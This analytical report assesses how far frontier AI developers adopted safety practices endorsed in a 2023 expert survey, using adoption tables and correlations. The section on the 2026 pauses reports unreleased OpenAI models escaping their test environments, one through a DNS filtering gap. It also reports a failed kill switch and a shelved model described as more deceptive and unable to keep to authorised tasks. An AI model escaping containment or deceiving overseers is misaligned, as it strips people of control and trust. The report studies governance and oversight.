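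Two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the 2023 survey, gave a more favourable assessment, speaking only for themselves, though their first reaction was rather negative. They thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking such a promise would draw far more scrutiny than admitting high risk in a published report. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

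They became more positive after studying the details. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would actually pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also valued the Risk Reports and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguards already in place. However, they thought it could have made further unconditional promises with little downside, such as requiring the board to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability. GovAI also says it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its remaining unconditional commitments.

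Anthropic's argument is strongest against a long pause by one company, which could let less careful rivals take the lead. It is weaker against a delay of a few weeks, and Anthropic later accepted such a delay without waiting for anyone else. The policy also fits poorly with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model it could not make safe enough. That promise made no exception for careless competitors.

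### What the other developers promise

At the end of 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI made the same promise in Seoul as the others.

OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt in development if a model reached the "critical" threshold before the company had specified adequate safeguards. It also let OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and say publicly what it was doing.

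Meta's 2025 framework called for development to stop when a model reached the highest risk level and Meta could not reduce the risk. But a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a harm, so Meta's model could drop below it if a competitor had an equally dangerous one, without either becoming safer.

In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind said it might put development on hold if safeguards were not ready. It has since made its strictest security recommendation depend on the rest of the field adopting it too. All four developers with halting conditions have therefore linked at least some of their precautions to what others do, although Anthropic has received most of the criticism for it.

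OpenAI's rule was tested on 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this called for stronger safeguards, and by 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra. A rule like this can lead a company to define and build safeguards quickly, but the company itself decides when they are good enough.

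### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause came before that announcement. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that on 18 August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Axios described it as a two-week pause affecting some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

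The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model had escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in its filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses.

During that pause, on 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

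The decision on GPT-6.1 is the closest of the three to what the survey's respondents endorsed, because OpenAI acted on test results rather than after an escape. But OpenAI withheld a product, and the survey statement was about development. The two training pauses match the statement's wording better, though OpenAI began them only after its containment had failed.

Anthropic's turn came on 30 November, when Amodei described three separate decisions, which some news reports ran together:

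- Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reported, because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough.
- It had limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei's account of this appears in Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

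The pretraining delay resembles the promise that Anthropic had withdrawn. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time. The company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

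### What made them stop?

None of these companies appears to have stopped because a published rule required it to. OpenAI's immediate reason was that two models had escaped within a few weeks, and more training in the same environment risked a third escape.

OpenAI was also under pressure from current and former staff. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that employees had resigned and former researchers' warnings had spread widely online by the time Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting in September. OpenAI was short of computing power too, and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan. A training pause may therefore have been a smaller sacrifice than usual, though there is no evidence that this was the reason for it.

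Anthropic faced similar pressure. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Days before Anthropic went public in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against the use of AI models to build more capable successors.

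Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the delay was announced. A single day's trading is little evidence of what a longer pause would cost, but it weakens the idea that shareholders will never accept one.

Amodei also wanted to set an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed legislation to slow it down. One proposal would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. It is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in the preceding months. That could slow its progress for longer than the six weeks.

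Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial delay. Companies will evidently accept a delay of this length without a binding pledge when the problem is visible and they expect to fix it soon. A pledge would matter more if the problem were hard to see or took a year to fix. Each company decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would at least require a written reason for resuming, although OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration.

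### Stopping a model in an emergency

A pause takes effect over days, which is too slow when a model is breaking into another company's computers. The survey statement was that labs should have and practise an emergency response plan, which might include switching systems off, overriding their outputs or restricting access.

OpenAI's September incident shows why practice matters. According to TechSpot, the company's kill switch failed. On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. Nine days later it announced its 35-second limit for stopping a job's output. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

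The automatic stop may prove more useful than the 35-second limit, because the limit starts only when somebody gives the order. A faster switch would not have helped with the Medicare breach until OpenAI noticed it.

Through version 2.2, Anthropic's policy committed it to developing procedures for incidents, including a pause in training, and to running exercises. The policy's governance section has not included this commitment since version 3.0. Anthropic now covers its response to safety incidents in a separate framework that it publishes to comply with California law. xAI's framework includes temporarily shutting down a system as a possible response to an imminent threat.

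### Who decides at each company

Anthropic has published the clearest account of how it decides whether the risks of its models are acceptable:

1. Its experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Other staff comment on it, and usually trusted outsiders do too.
2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.
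3. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. They must approve the report in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other developers already create. This exception is sensible because, if other developers were reckless, that argument could justify almost anything.

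Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the nearest equivalent to a chief risk officer at any of the five developers. The officer approves relevant decisions about models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the Responsible Scaling Policy has enough resources, and receives reports of violations. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. That gave the role authority but little independence, because Kaplan also helped lead the research that the officer might have to stop. Banks usually separate risk oversight from the work being overseen for that reason.

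The trust has more power over who runs Anthropic than over particular models, and the policy does not ordinarily let it block a release. The chief executive and the scaling officer can also propose changes to the policy that constrains them, but the board must approve those changes after consulting the trust.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and advises leadership on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Leadership can reject that advice, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse leadership's decision, and since September 2024 it has had the authority to delay a release. This gives OpenAI a stronger formal check on individual launches than Anthropic has, provided the committee gets the information it needs in time and is willing to overrule the executives.

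Google DeepMind's framework refers decisions to appropriate governance bodies, but outsiders cannot easily tell which of them makes the final decision. It is also unclear whether DeepMind's leaders could hold back a model that the rest of Google wanted to put in its products. At Meta, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so even a determined board committee would struggle to stop a model he wanted.

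SaferAI's scores suggest that these structures are rare. Across the twelve frameworks it graded at the end of 2025, the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and seven had no role for internal audit. The survey defines internal auditors as independent of senior management and reporting directly to the board. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but does not say that the reviewers will be independent of the people they review.

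The frameworks also fall short of enterprise risk management because they mostly cover a short list of catastrophes, not all of a company's risks.

### Employees who object

An employee may know a decision is reckless long before the board or a regulator does, which is a good reason for the whistleblower protection one respondent proposed in 2023.

Anthropic's staff can report suspected violations of its policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient other than the scaling officer. At least one of the alternatives is an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on reports, including unsubstantiated ones. Anthropic promises to protect people who make reports, and not to use non-disparagement agreements that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns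 in public.

OpenAI changed its rules only after journalists revealed in May 2024 that departing employees risked losing their equity if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. It then released former employees from those terms, and later that year published a policy on raising concerns.

California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law mainly protects staff who assess or manage safety risks, so an engineer in another role who notices a problem may have less protection.

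Protection also does little for people who cannot see the evidence. Until July 2026, Anthropic shared unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 people, while other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic has a good security reason for the change, but fewer employees can now check the full case for going ahead.

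### Adoption levels

A pause counts here if a developer halts or postpones frontier training because it judges its safeguards inadequate. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore reach level 2 in 2026, although Anthropic has weakened its written promise. The other three developers reach level 1 for signing the Seoul commitments.

OpenAI reaches level 2 on emergency response because it has described working systems for stopping jobs, while Anthropic and xAI have written plans. A policy counts as a public account of decision-making only if it makes clear who has the final say, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee counts as a board risk committee, but general corporate audit and risk committees count only if the company says they oversee severe AI risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer counts as a chief risk officer.

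Signing the safety chapter of the EU code does not earn a company a level for any of the last four practices in the table. The code requires companies to assign responsibility for risk but gives them some choice in how they do it.

The counts are minimums, and the remaining developers are at level 0 or unclear. An asterisk marks a practice that SB 53 requires at least in part.

| Practice | Agreed in 2023 | State in May 2023 | End of 2025 (levels 1 / 2 / 3) | Late 2026 (levels 1 / 2 / 3) |
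|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response plan* | 96.1% | No public information | 2 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 0 |
| Pausing development of dangerous models | 92.2% | Unclear | 5 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 2 / 0 |
| Public account of high-stakes decisions* | 86.8% | Unclear | 0 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 0 |
| Internal audit | 86.3% | None found | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Board risk committee | 81.1% | None found | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
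| Chief risk officer | 78.9% | None found | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| Enterprise risk management | 56.9% | Unclear | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

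## Were the most strongly endorsed practices adopted most?

Expert support matched adoption only at the extremes. The five practices with the highest mean scores in the 2023 survey are all widespread, and the three with the lowest are absent at all five developers. Among the other 36 practices with adoption levels, those with stronger expert support were not more widely adopted.

### The combined scores

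The average level below is the mean across the five developers, counting a developer with no level as 0. In late 2026, for example, one developer is at level 1 for pre-deployment risk assessment and four are at level 2, so the average is 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8. The highest possible average is 3.

| Practice | Mean score, 2023 | Agreed | Average level, end of 2025 | Average level, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
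| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.90 | 98.0% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.88 | 98.0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | 98.0% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Safety restrictions on use | 1.80 | 98.0% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| External red teaming | 1.76 | 98.0% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Monitoring of use | 1.75 | 98.0% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Security incident response plan | 1.74 | 97.4% | 0.0 | 0.2 |
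| Evaluations after deployment | 1.73 | 97.3% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Reporting safety incidents | 1.72 | 96.1% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Emergency response plan | 1.65 | 96.1% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Risk assessment before training | 1.65 | 94.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Protection against espionage | 1.63 | 97.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pausing development of dangerous models | 1.61 | 92.2% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Scrutiny that grows with capability | 1.58 | 94.1% | 0.0 | 0.2 |
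| Publishing an alignment strategy | 1.50 | 89.7% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bug bounties | 1.50 | 94.1% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sharing security information across the industry | 1.49 | 92.1% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Compliance with security standards | 1.48 | 78.4% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Publishing risk assessments | 1.43 | 86.5% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Two-person control of critical decisions | 1.43 | 84.2% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Publishing the results of outside scrutiny | 1.42 | 89.5% | 1.0 | 2.4 |
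| Security that eventually matches intelligence agencies | 1.40 | 88.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Board risk committee | 1.39 | 81.1% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chief risk officer | 1.38 | 78.9% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Public account of high-stakes decisions | 1.38 | 86.8% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Publishing views on AGI risk | 1.37 | 86.3% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Customer identity checks | 1.35 | 86.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Governance audits | 1.34 | 86.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
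| Staged deployment | 1.33 | 92.2% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Background checks | 1.33 | 81.6% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Containment of dangerous models | 1.33 | 80.4% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Tracking copies of weights | 1.31 | 76.9% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Internal audit | 1.29 | 86.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No unsafe open-sourcing | 1.25 | 84.3% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Researcher access to deployed models | 1.22 | 84.3% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Access only through the developer's interface | 1.19 | 76.5% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
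| Repeating the assessment for updated models | 1.14 | 80.4% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Registering large training runs | 1.06 | 78.4% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Enterprise risk management | 1.00 | 56.9% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Treating internal use like external release | 0.97 | 77.8% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Notifying a government before deployment | 0.90 | 72.5% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Scrutiny by rival labs before release | 0.72 | 59.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
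| Avoiding capability jumps | 0.64 | 56.8% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 0.44 | 42.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In late 2026 the ten most endorsed practices average 1.38 for adoption and the ten least endorsed average 0.80. Almost all of this difference comes from the top five, which average 1.92. The next five average 0.84, hardly more than the bottom ten. (Emergency response plans and risk assessment before training tie for tenth place, so the top ten includes the one with the higher share of agreement.)

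The bottom ten are themselves split. Five are at zero, while four score between 1.6 and 2.0.

### The rank correlation

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. Each practice gets one rank for its mean score and one for its average level in late 2026. Tied practices each get the average of the places they occupy. For example, the seven practices with a level of 2.0 occupy places 2 to 8, so each gets rank 5.

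| Practice | Rank by mean score | Rank by average level | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Risk assessment before training | 10.5 | 40.5 | 30 | 900 |
| Notifying a government before deployment | 41 | 10 | 31 | 961 |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 44 | 40.5 | 3.5 | 12.25 |

The squared differences for all 44 practices add up to 8,862.5. The standard formula is 1 − 6S ÷ (n³ − n), where S is that sum and n is the number of practices. It gives 0.38, or 0.37 after correcting for ties, which is a modest positive relationship. The levels for the end of 2025 give 0.32.

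Some of the zeros are doubtful, because four of the area tables give only minimum counts. Moving every developer without a level in those tables up to level 1 changes 72 of the 220 scores and lowers the correlation to 0.29. (Anthropic's 0 for capability jumps stays, since it rests on evidence.)

The choice of practices matters more. Leaving out the top five lowers the correlation to 0.19, and leaving out the bottom three as well lowers it to 0.00. Leaving out researcher access and interface-only access instead raises it to 0.47. Those two practices score 2.0 largely because these companies make money by selling access through an interface.

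### Why the test is weak

Of the 44 practices, 39 had between 76% and 98% agreement, so the test mostly compares strong support with slightly stronger support. At 85% agreement among 51 people, the standard error (a measure of how far chance could shift the figure) is about 5 percentage points. For 19 practices, only 36 to 39 people answered, which raises the standard error to about 6 points. Both estimates assume a random sample, which the survey did not have.

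Differences between nearby ranks therefore mean little. Even bug bounties, which rank about 16 places above tracking copies of weights, have a mean score only 0.19 higher (1.50 against 1.31), and the standard error of that gap is about 0.17. Among the 25 compulsory statements, which all 51 people answered, the correlation between endorsement and adoption is 0.27.

Averaging the adoption levels treats the step from silence to a written policy as equal to the step from company evidence to outside confirmation. Some practices are also much easier to satisfy than others. A developer reaches level 2 on researcher access by selling an ordinary subscription, while level 2 on two-person control would require evidence from inside its systems.

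The data are so noisy that a moderate link between endorsement and adoption could easily go undetected. They do rule out a tight link, because 94.1% of the 51 respondents agreed with risk assessment before training, yet its adoption is at zero. Chance variation among that many respondents cannot explain the gap.

### Other explanations

Adoption differs more when the same 44 practices are grouped by other features. The groups are small and overlap, and assigning practices to them takes judgement, so the comparison can suggest causes but not establish them.

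| Group | Practices | Mean score, 2023 | Average level, end of 2025 | Average level, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some lab already did it or recommended it in May 2023 | 8 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| The survey authors found no public sign of it | 7 | 1.54 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Law requires it at least in part | 11 | 1.42 | 1.04 | 1.18 |
| Outsiders can see it directly | 8 | 1.38 | 1.43 | 1.75 |
| Information security | 8 | 1.46 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
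| Needs rivals to take part | 3 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Gives a formal say over risk to someone outside the teams building models | 4 | 1.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All practices | 44 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Schuett and colleagues found that labs already followed seven of the practices in May 2023, such as red teaming and monitoring of use, and that OpenAI recommended an eighth, customer identity checks. These eight practices now have an average adoption score of 1.60. The seven practices for which they found nothing public average 0.51, although respondents endorsed them almost as strongly.

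Existing practice is therefore a much better predictor of adoption than endorsement. The comparison slightly favors existing practice, since a company that had a red team in 2023 only had to keep it. But this head start doesn't explain every score. Identity checks remain at 0.8, and government notice reached 1.8 even though no established practice was identified for it.

The eleven practices that California or EU law requires, at least in part, have an average score of 1.18, compared with 0.92 for the rest. But they were already ahead at the end of 2025, before California's law took effect, and during 2026 they gained 0.15 while the other practices gained 0.20.

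One reason may be that legislators chose practices the leading companies already followed. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues described a sequence in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators write the standards into law. Companies may also have acted before the law took effect. The Future of Life Institute notes that all five developers published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The figures show that the practices covered by law did not increase their lead in adoption during its first year, but they don't show that law has no effect.

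**Visibility.** Eight practices consist of publishing something or offering something that outsiders can use or check, such as a bug bounty. They had average support in 2023 and now score 1.75 for adoption. The eight information security practices had slightly more support but score 0.60.

Much of this gap comes from the scale, because good security leaves little public evidence. The Future of Life Institute chose not to grade spending on model weight security for the same reason. Companies may also prefer practices that earn them credit, but these scores cannot separate that preference from measurement bias.

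However, poor visibility is a weak explanation for the missing governance roles, because a company can easily disclose that it has appointed a chief risk officer without helping an attacker.

Participants in the survey's workshop warned that labs might give up profit for safety only if other labs did the same. They also mentioned the incentive to race, on the argument that a less responsible developer would otherwise win. Wang and colleagues similarly expect measures that need coordinated action to do worse when they are voluntary.

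This explanation only partly fits the three practices that need rivals to take part. Most developers share security information, which also helps protect the company that shares it. Developers have not adopted the other two, notifying other labs and letting them examine unreleased models, but these were also among the least popular practices, so low support explains their absence equally well.

Respondents supported pausing far more than notifying a government before deployment (mean scores of 1.61 and 0.90), but pausing has the lower adoption score, at 1.4 compared with 1.8 for notification. At the end of 2025 pausing scored only 1.0, based entirely on promises. Giving a government institute early access brings a developer free expert testing and need not delay a launch, whereas a pause holds the developer back while rivals continue. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and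 OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing within days of one another in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All these calls depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that others could verify. OpenAI and Anthropic later halted or delayed training on their own, but only for weeks.

Practices that concern control over decisions (board risk committees, chief risk officers, internal audit and governance audits) have the lowest average score in the table, at 0.25. Their scores did not change in 2026.

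The gap in adoption between dangerous capability evaluations (2.0) and chief risk officers (0.4) is suggestive, but respondents also endorsed evaluations much more strongly. Publishing views on AGI risk is a fairer comparison for chief risk officers, because respondents endorsed the two practices about equally (mean scores of 1.38 and 1.37). All five developers have published their views, but only one has anything close to a chief risk officer. An independent risk officer might say no to executives, while publishing an essay about risk leaves them free to decide as they like.

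The lab staff who answered gave board risk committees a mean score of 1.61, against 1.08 for everyone else, and chief risk officers 1.53, against 1.25, so opposition among lab employees is not an obvious cause. They supported internal audit less than others did (1.12 against 1.55). Only 12 people outside the labs answered the first two questions, so these differences could be due to chance. In any case, most employees cannot create a board committee, even if they favour one.

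### How far copying the best would go

The grades in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* support the same conclusion. A company that copied all the best existing provisions would score 54%, three times the median. SaferAI calls this score the "peer ceiling".

| Area of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
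| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy practices from banks and other industries. SaferAI suggests that companies can only do so well at risk analysis because its methods are still being developed. A company can therefore more reasonably blame a lack of known methods for vague risk thresholds than for not having an audit team.

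Size and resources do not explain the governance scores either. Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%, but Meta (15%) and Google DeepMind (12%) scored lower than the Korean company Naver (18%). SaferAI read only the frameworks, so Google may have committees that its framework does not mention. The Future of Life Institute looked at more evidence and still recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit. It also urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group.

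Wang and colleagues found a different pattern among the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest, each with at least 60%, and companies that signed early tended to do better. These findings largely overlap, because all seven original signatories except Inflection belonged to the Forum. Membership may encourage better practice, but there are simpler explanations. Two of the 30 indicators cover a forum or similar mechanism for sharing information, so joining one probably earned points directly. Several later signatories also hardly develop models, which may have lowered their scores.

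The same exercise can be done for the five developers scored here. A company that matched the highest level any of them had reached on each practice would average 1.55 in late 2026, compared with the actual average of 0.98. At least one developer has reached level 2 or higher on 28 of the 44 practices, so most of the improvement would not require inventing anything new.

Copying one another would not help the five developers with the eight practices on which they all score zero. Four of these practices had less than 60% agreement in 2023. The other four are risk assessment before training (supported by 48 of the 51 respondents), internal audit, registering large training runs, and security that eventually matches that of intelligence agencies.

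## Did experts bring about what was adopted?

Experts influenced what developers adopted, but there is little sign that the 2023 survey did. People who wrote or answered the survey later advised governments, graded companies and, in at least one case, rewrote a developer's policy. But labs already followed many of the practices before the survey, and several changes in 2026 came after accidents or after models became much better at hacking.

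Four accounts could explain the pattern of adoption, and each predicts something different.

| Account | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Experts persuaded developers | Practices that no lab followed in 2023 spread after experts endorsed them |
| The survey recorded what labs already did or planned | Existing practices lead, and adoption matches the preferences of lab staff |
| Governments turned expert advice into duties | Expert proposals appear in official texts, then at the companies those texts cover |
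| Incidents, customers and competition drove adoption | Changes follow accidents, sales or rivals' decisions, whatever experts thought |

More than one explanation can be true. For example, an accident may force a company to act, and the company may then follow an old expert proposal.

### What labs were already doing

The survey's design suggests that it mostly recorded existing practice, because Schuett and colleagues took many of its statements from what labs already did or planned to do. Practices that at least one lab followed or recommended in 2023 now score about three times as high for adoption as those with no public sign of either at any lab that year.

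Some respondents had also written sources that the survey used. Part of the evidence that Google DeepMind was working on dangerous capability evaluations was a post by Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah, who both answered the survey. The proposal for governance audits came from a paper whose authors included Jonas Schuett, who led the survey, and Hannah Rose Kirk, who answered it. Some respondents were therefore endorsing their own work, which is unsurprising in a small field and doesn't make anyone's answers insincere.

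However, some of the survey's statements described practices that specialists wanted labs to start, such as having a chief risk officer and an internal audit team, which no lab appeared to have. Developers have mostly not adopted these practices, which counts against the idea that the endorsements persuaded them.

### Did adoption follow insiders or outsiders?

If the survey mainly reflected the labs' own plans, adoption should match the answers of lab staff better than those of everyone else.

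Schuett and colleagues reported that lab staff agreed more on average (1.54) than academics (1.16) or civil society (1.36), and that both differences were statistically significant. The test pooled all the ratings, so it could count one enthusiastic person up to 50 times. The reported averages also conflict with the paper's table of mean scores for each statement, which average 1.42 for lab staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society across all 50 statements. Giving less weight to the optional statements, which fewer people answered, does not remove the discrepancy. It is therefore doubtful that lab staff agreed more overall.

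The groups did differ on particular practices. The first four rows below show the scored practices for which lab staff's support was lowest relative to that of other respondents, and the last four show those for which it was highest.

| Practice | Lab staff | Everyone else | Average adoption level, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying a government before deployment | 0.55 | 1.23 | 1.8 |
| Pausing development of dangerous models | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
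| Enterprise risk management | 0.71 | 1.24 | 0.0 |
| Compliance with security standards | 1.27 | 1.79 | 0.6 |
| Publishing risk assessments | 1.65 | 1.17 | 1.6 |
| Researcher access to deployed models | 1.38 | 0.90 | 2.0 |
| Board risk committee | 1.61 | 1.08 | 0.4 |
| Scrutiny by rival labs before release | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.0 |

The average adoption level is 0.95 for the four practices that lab staff liked less and 1.0 for the four they liked more. Adoption did not clearly follow either group.

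Across all 44 practices, the rank correlation between a practice's mean score and its adoption is 0.40 for scores from lab staff and 0.25 for scores from everyone else. Chance alone could easily shift either figure by 0.15, so the difference is little evidence that lab staff's scores matched adoption more closely.

None of the differences on the 50 individual statements was statistically significant. Three were more than twice their standard error (pausing, notifying governments and scrutiny by rival labs), but chance would produce two or three that large.

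Lab staff were least enthusiastic about notifying governments and pausing, but developers adopted only the first widely. Most developers now notify at least one government by giving an institute early access to models, although lab staff were lukewarm about the idea and academics much keener. Developers' written policies on pausing later moved closer to the sceptics' view. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. Two of the four still stopped or delayed training in 2026.

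The views of lab staff are also a poor guide to what their employers wanted, because respondents answered as individuals.

### The UK government's list

The UK government published a menu of safety processes in October 2023, five months after the survey. It is the first official document where the survey's influence would be likely to appear. Its footnotes do not cite the survey, but one cites a paper on regulating frontier AI that Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the survey, wrote with others.

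The acknowledgements in the government's document show a closer connection to the survey. The government thanked the Centre for the Governance of AI, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, among others, for contributions that included commenting on drafts and suggesting practices. Named survey respondents worked at all three. The government also showed the document to the companies before publishing it, so the companies had a chance to influence it too.

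Some of the UK government's wording is similar to the survey's. The survey asked whether labs should report "accidents and near misses" to governments and gave an AI incident database as an example. The UK government wanted companies to report incidents and near misses to the authorities, and mentioned the same kind of database. It also recommended assessing risks before training, releasing models on a small scale first, checking customers' identities, and practising how to withdraw a model.

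The government may have borrowed these ideas from the survey, but both could have drawn on the same literature. For instance, the survey cited a 2021 paper on the AI Incident Database. The overlap is also incomplete, because the government called for "internal checks and balances" without mentioning a chief risk officer or an internal audit team.

This voluntary advice had uneven results. Developers have since adopted staged release and identity checks to some extent, but there is no public sign that they conduct risk assessments before training.

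### The EU's code of practice

The link to the EU's code is stronger. In May 2023 Schuett and colleagues pointed out that the risk management article of the proposed AI Act did not explicitly mention internal audit, chief risk officers, board risk committees or enterprise risk management. They wanted their findings to inform the debate. Two years later, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) included the first three among its examples of how a company could assign responsibility for severe risks:

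- A committee of the board, such as a risk committee, oversees how the company manages these risks.
- An executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work. This person must not also run research or product development.
- A head of internal audit, or someone similar, tells the board whether the company's risk management is adequate.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Anderljung, a member of the survey team, as a vice-chair of Working Group 4, which dealt with governance. Anderljung therefore helped lead the drafting, which is the clearest way the survey team could have influenced an official text.

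It still does not show that the survey's percentages affected the code. The code's arrangement resembles the "three lines of defence", an established way of organising risk management in which managers are responsible for the risks, a separate team monitors them and internal auditors check both. Schuett wrote about applying it to AI in 2022, before the survey. Others with a background in corporate risk management could have proposed much the same text.

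The drafters also had to listen to the companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs described several rounds of drafting, with feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts. They said the work involved "difficult trade-offs".

The code names one expert source, RAND's report on securing model weights, as an example of guidance that companies can follow. A regulator can refer directly to the specific security measures listed in that report, which is much harder to do with a statement that labs should take "adequate measures" against espionage.

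So far, the governance provisions have made no visible difference at the five scored developers. Some may have complied without the public knowing, because the code lets companies choose other arrangements and they send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission said it would enforce the Act's obligations for general-purpose models with fines from 2 August 2026. The chairs warned that the AI Office needed far more staff.

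### Where the company frameworks came from

The history of company safety frameworks suggests that the survey did not bring about their adoption. According to GovAI, Anthropic published the first framework, many other companies modelled theirs on it, and the frameworks then became a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU. GovAI ran the survey, so it had good reason to mention any connection it knew of, but its account does not include the survey.

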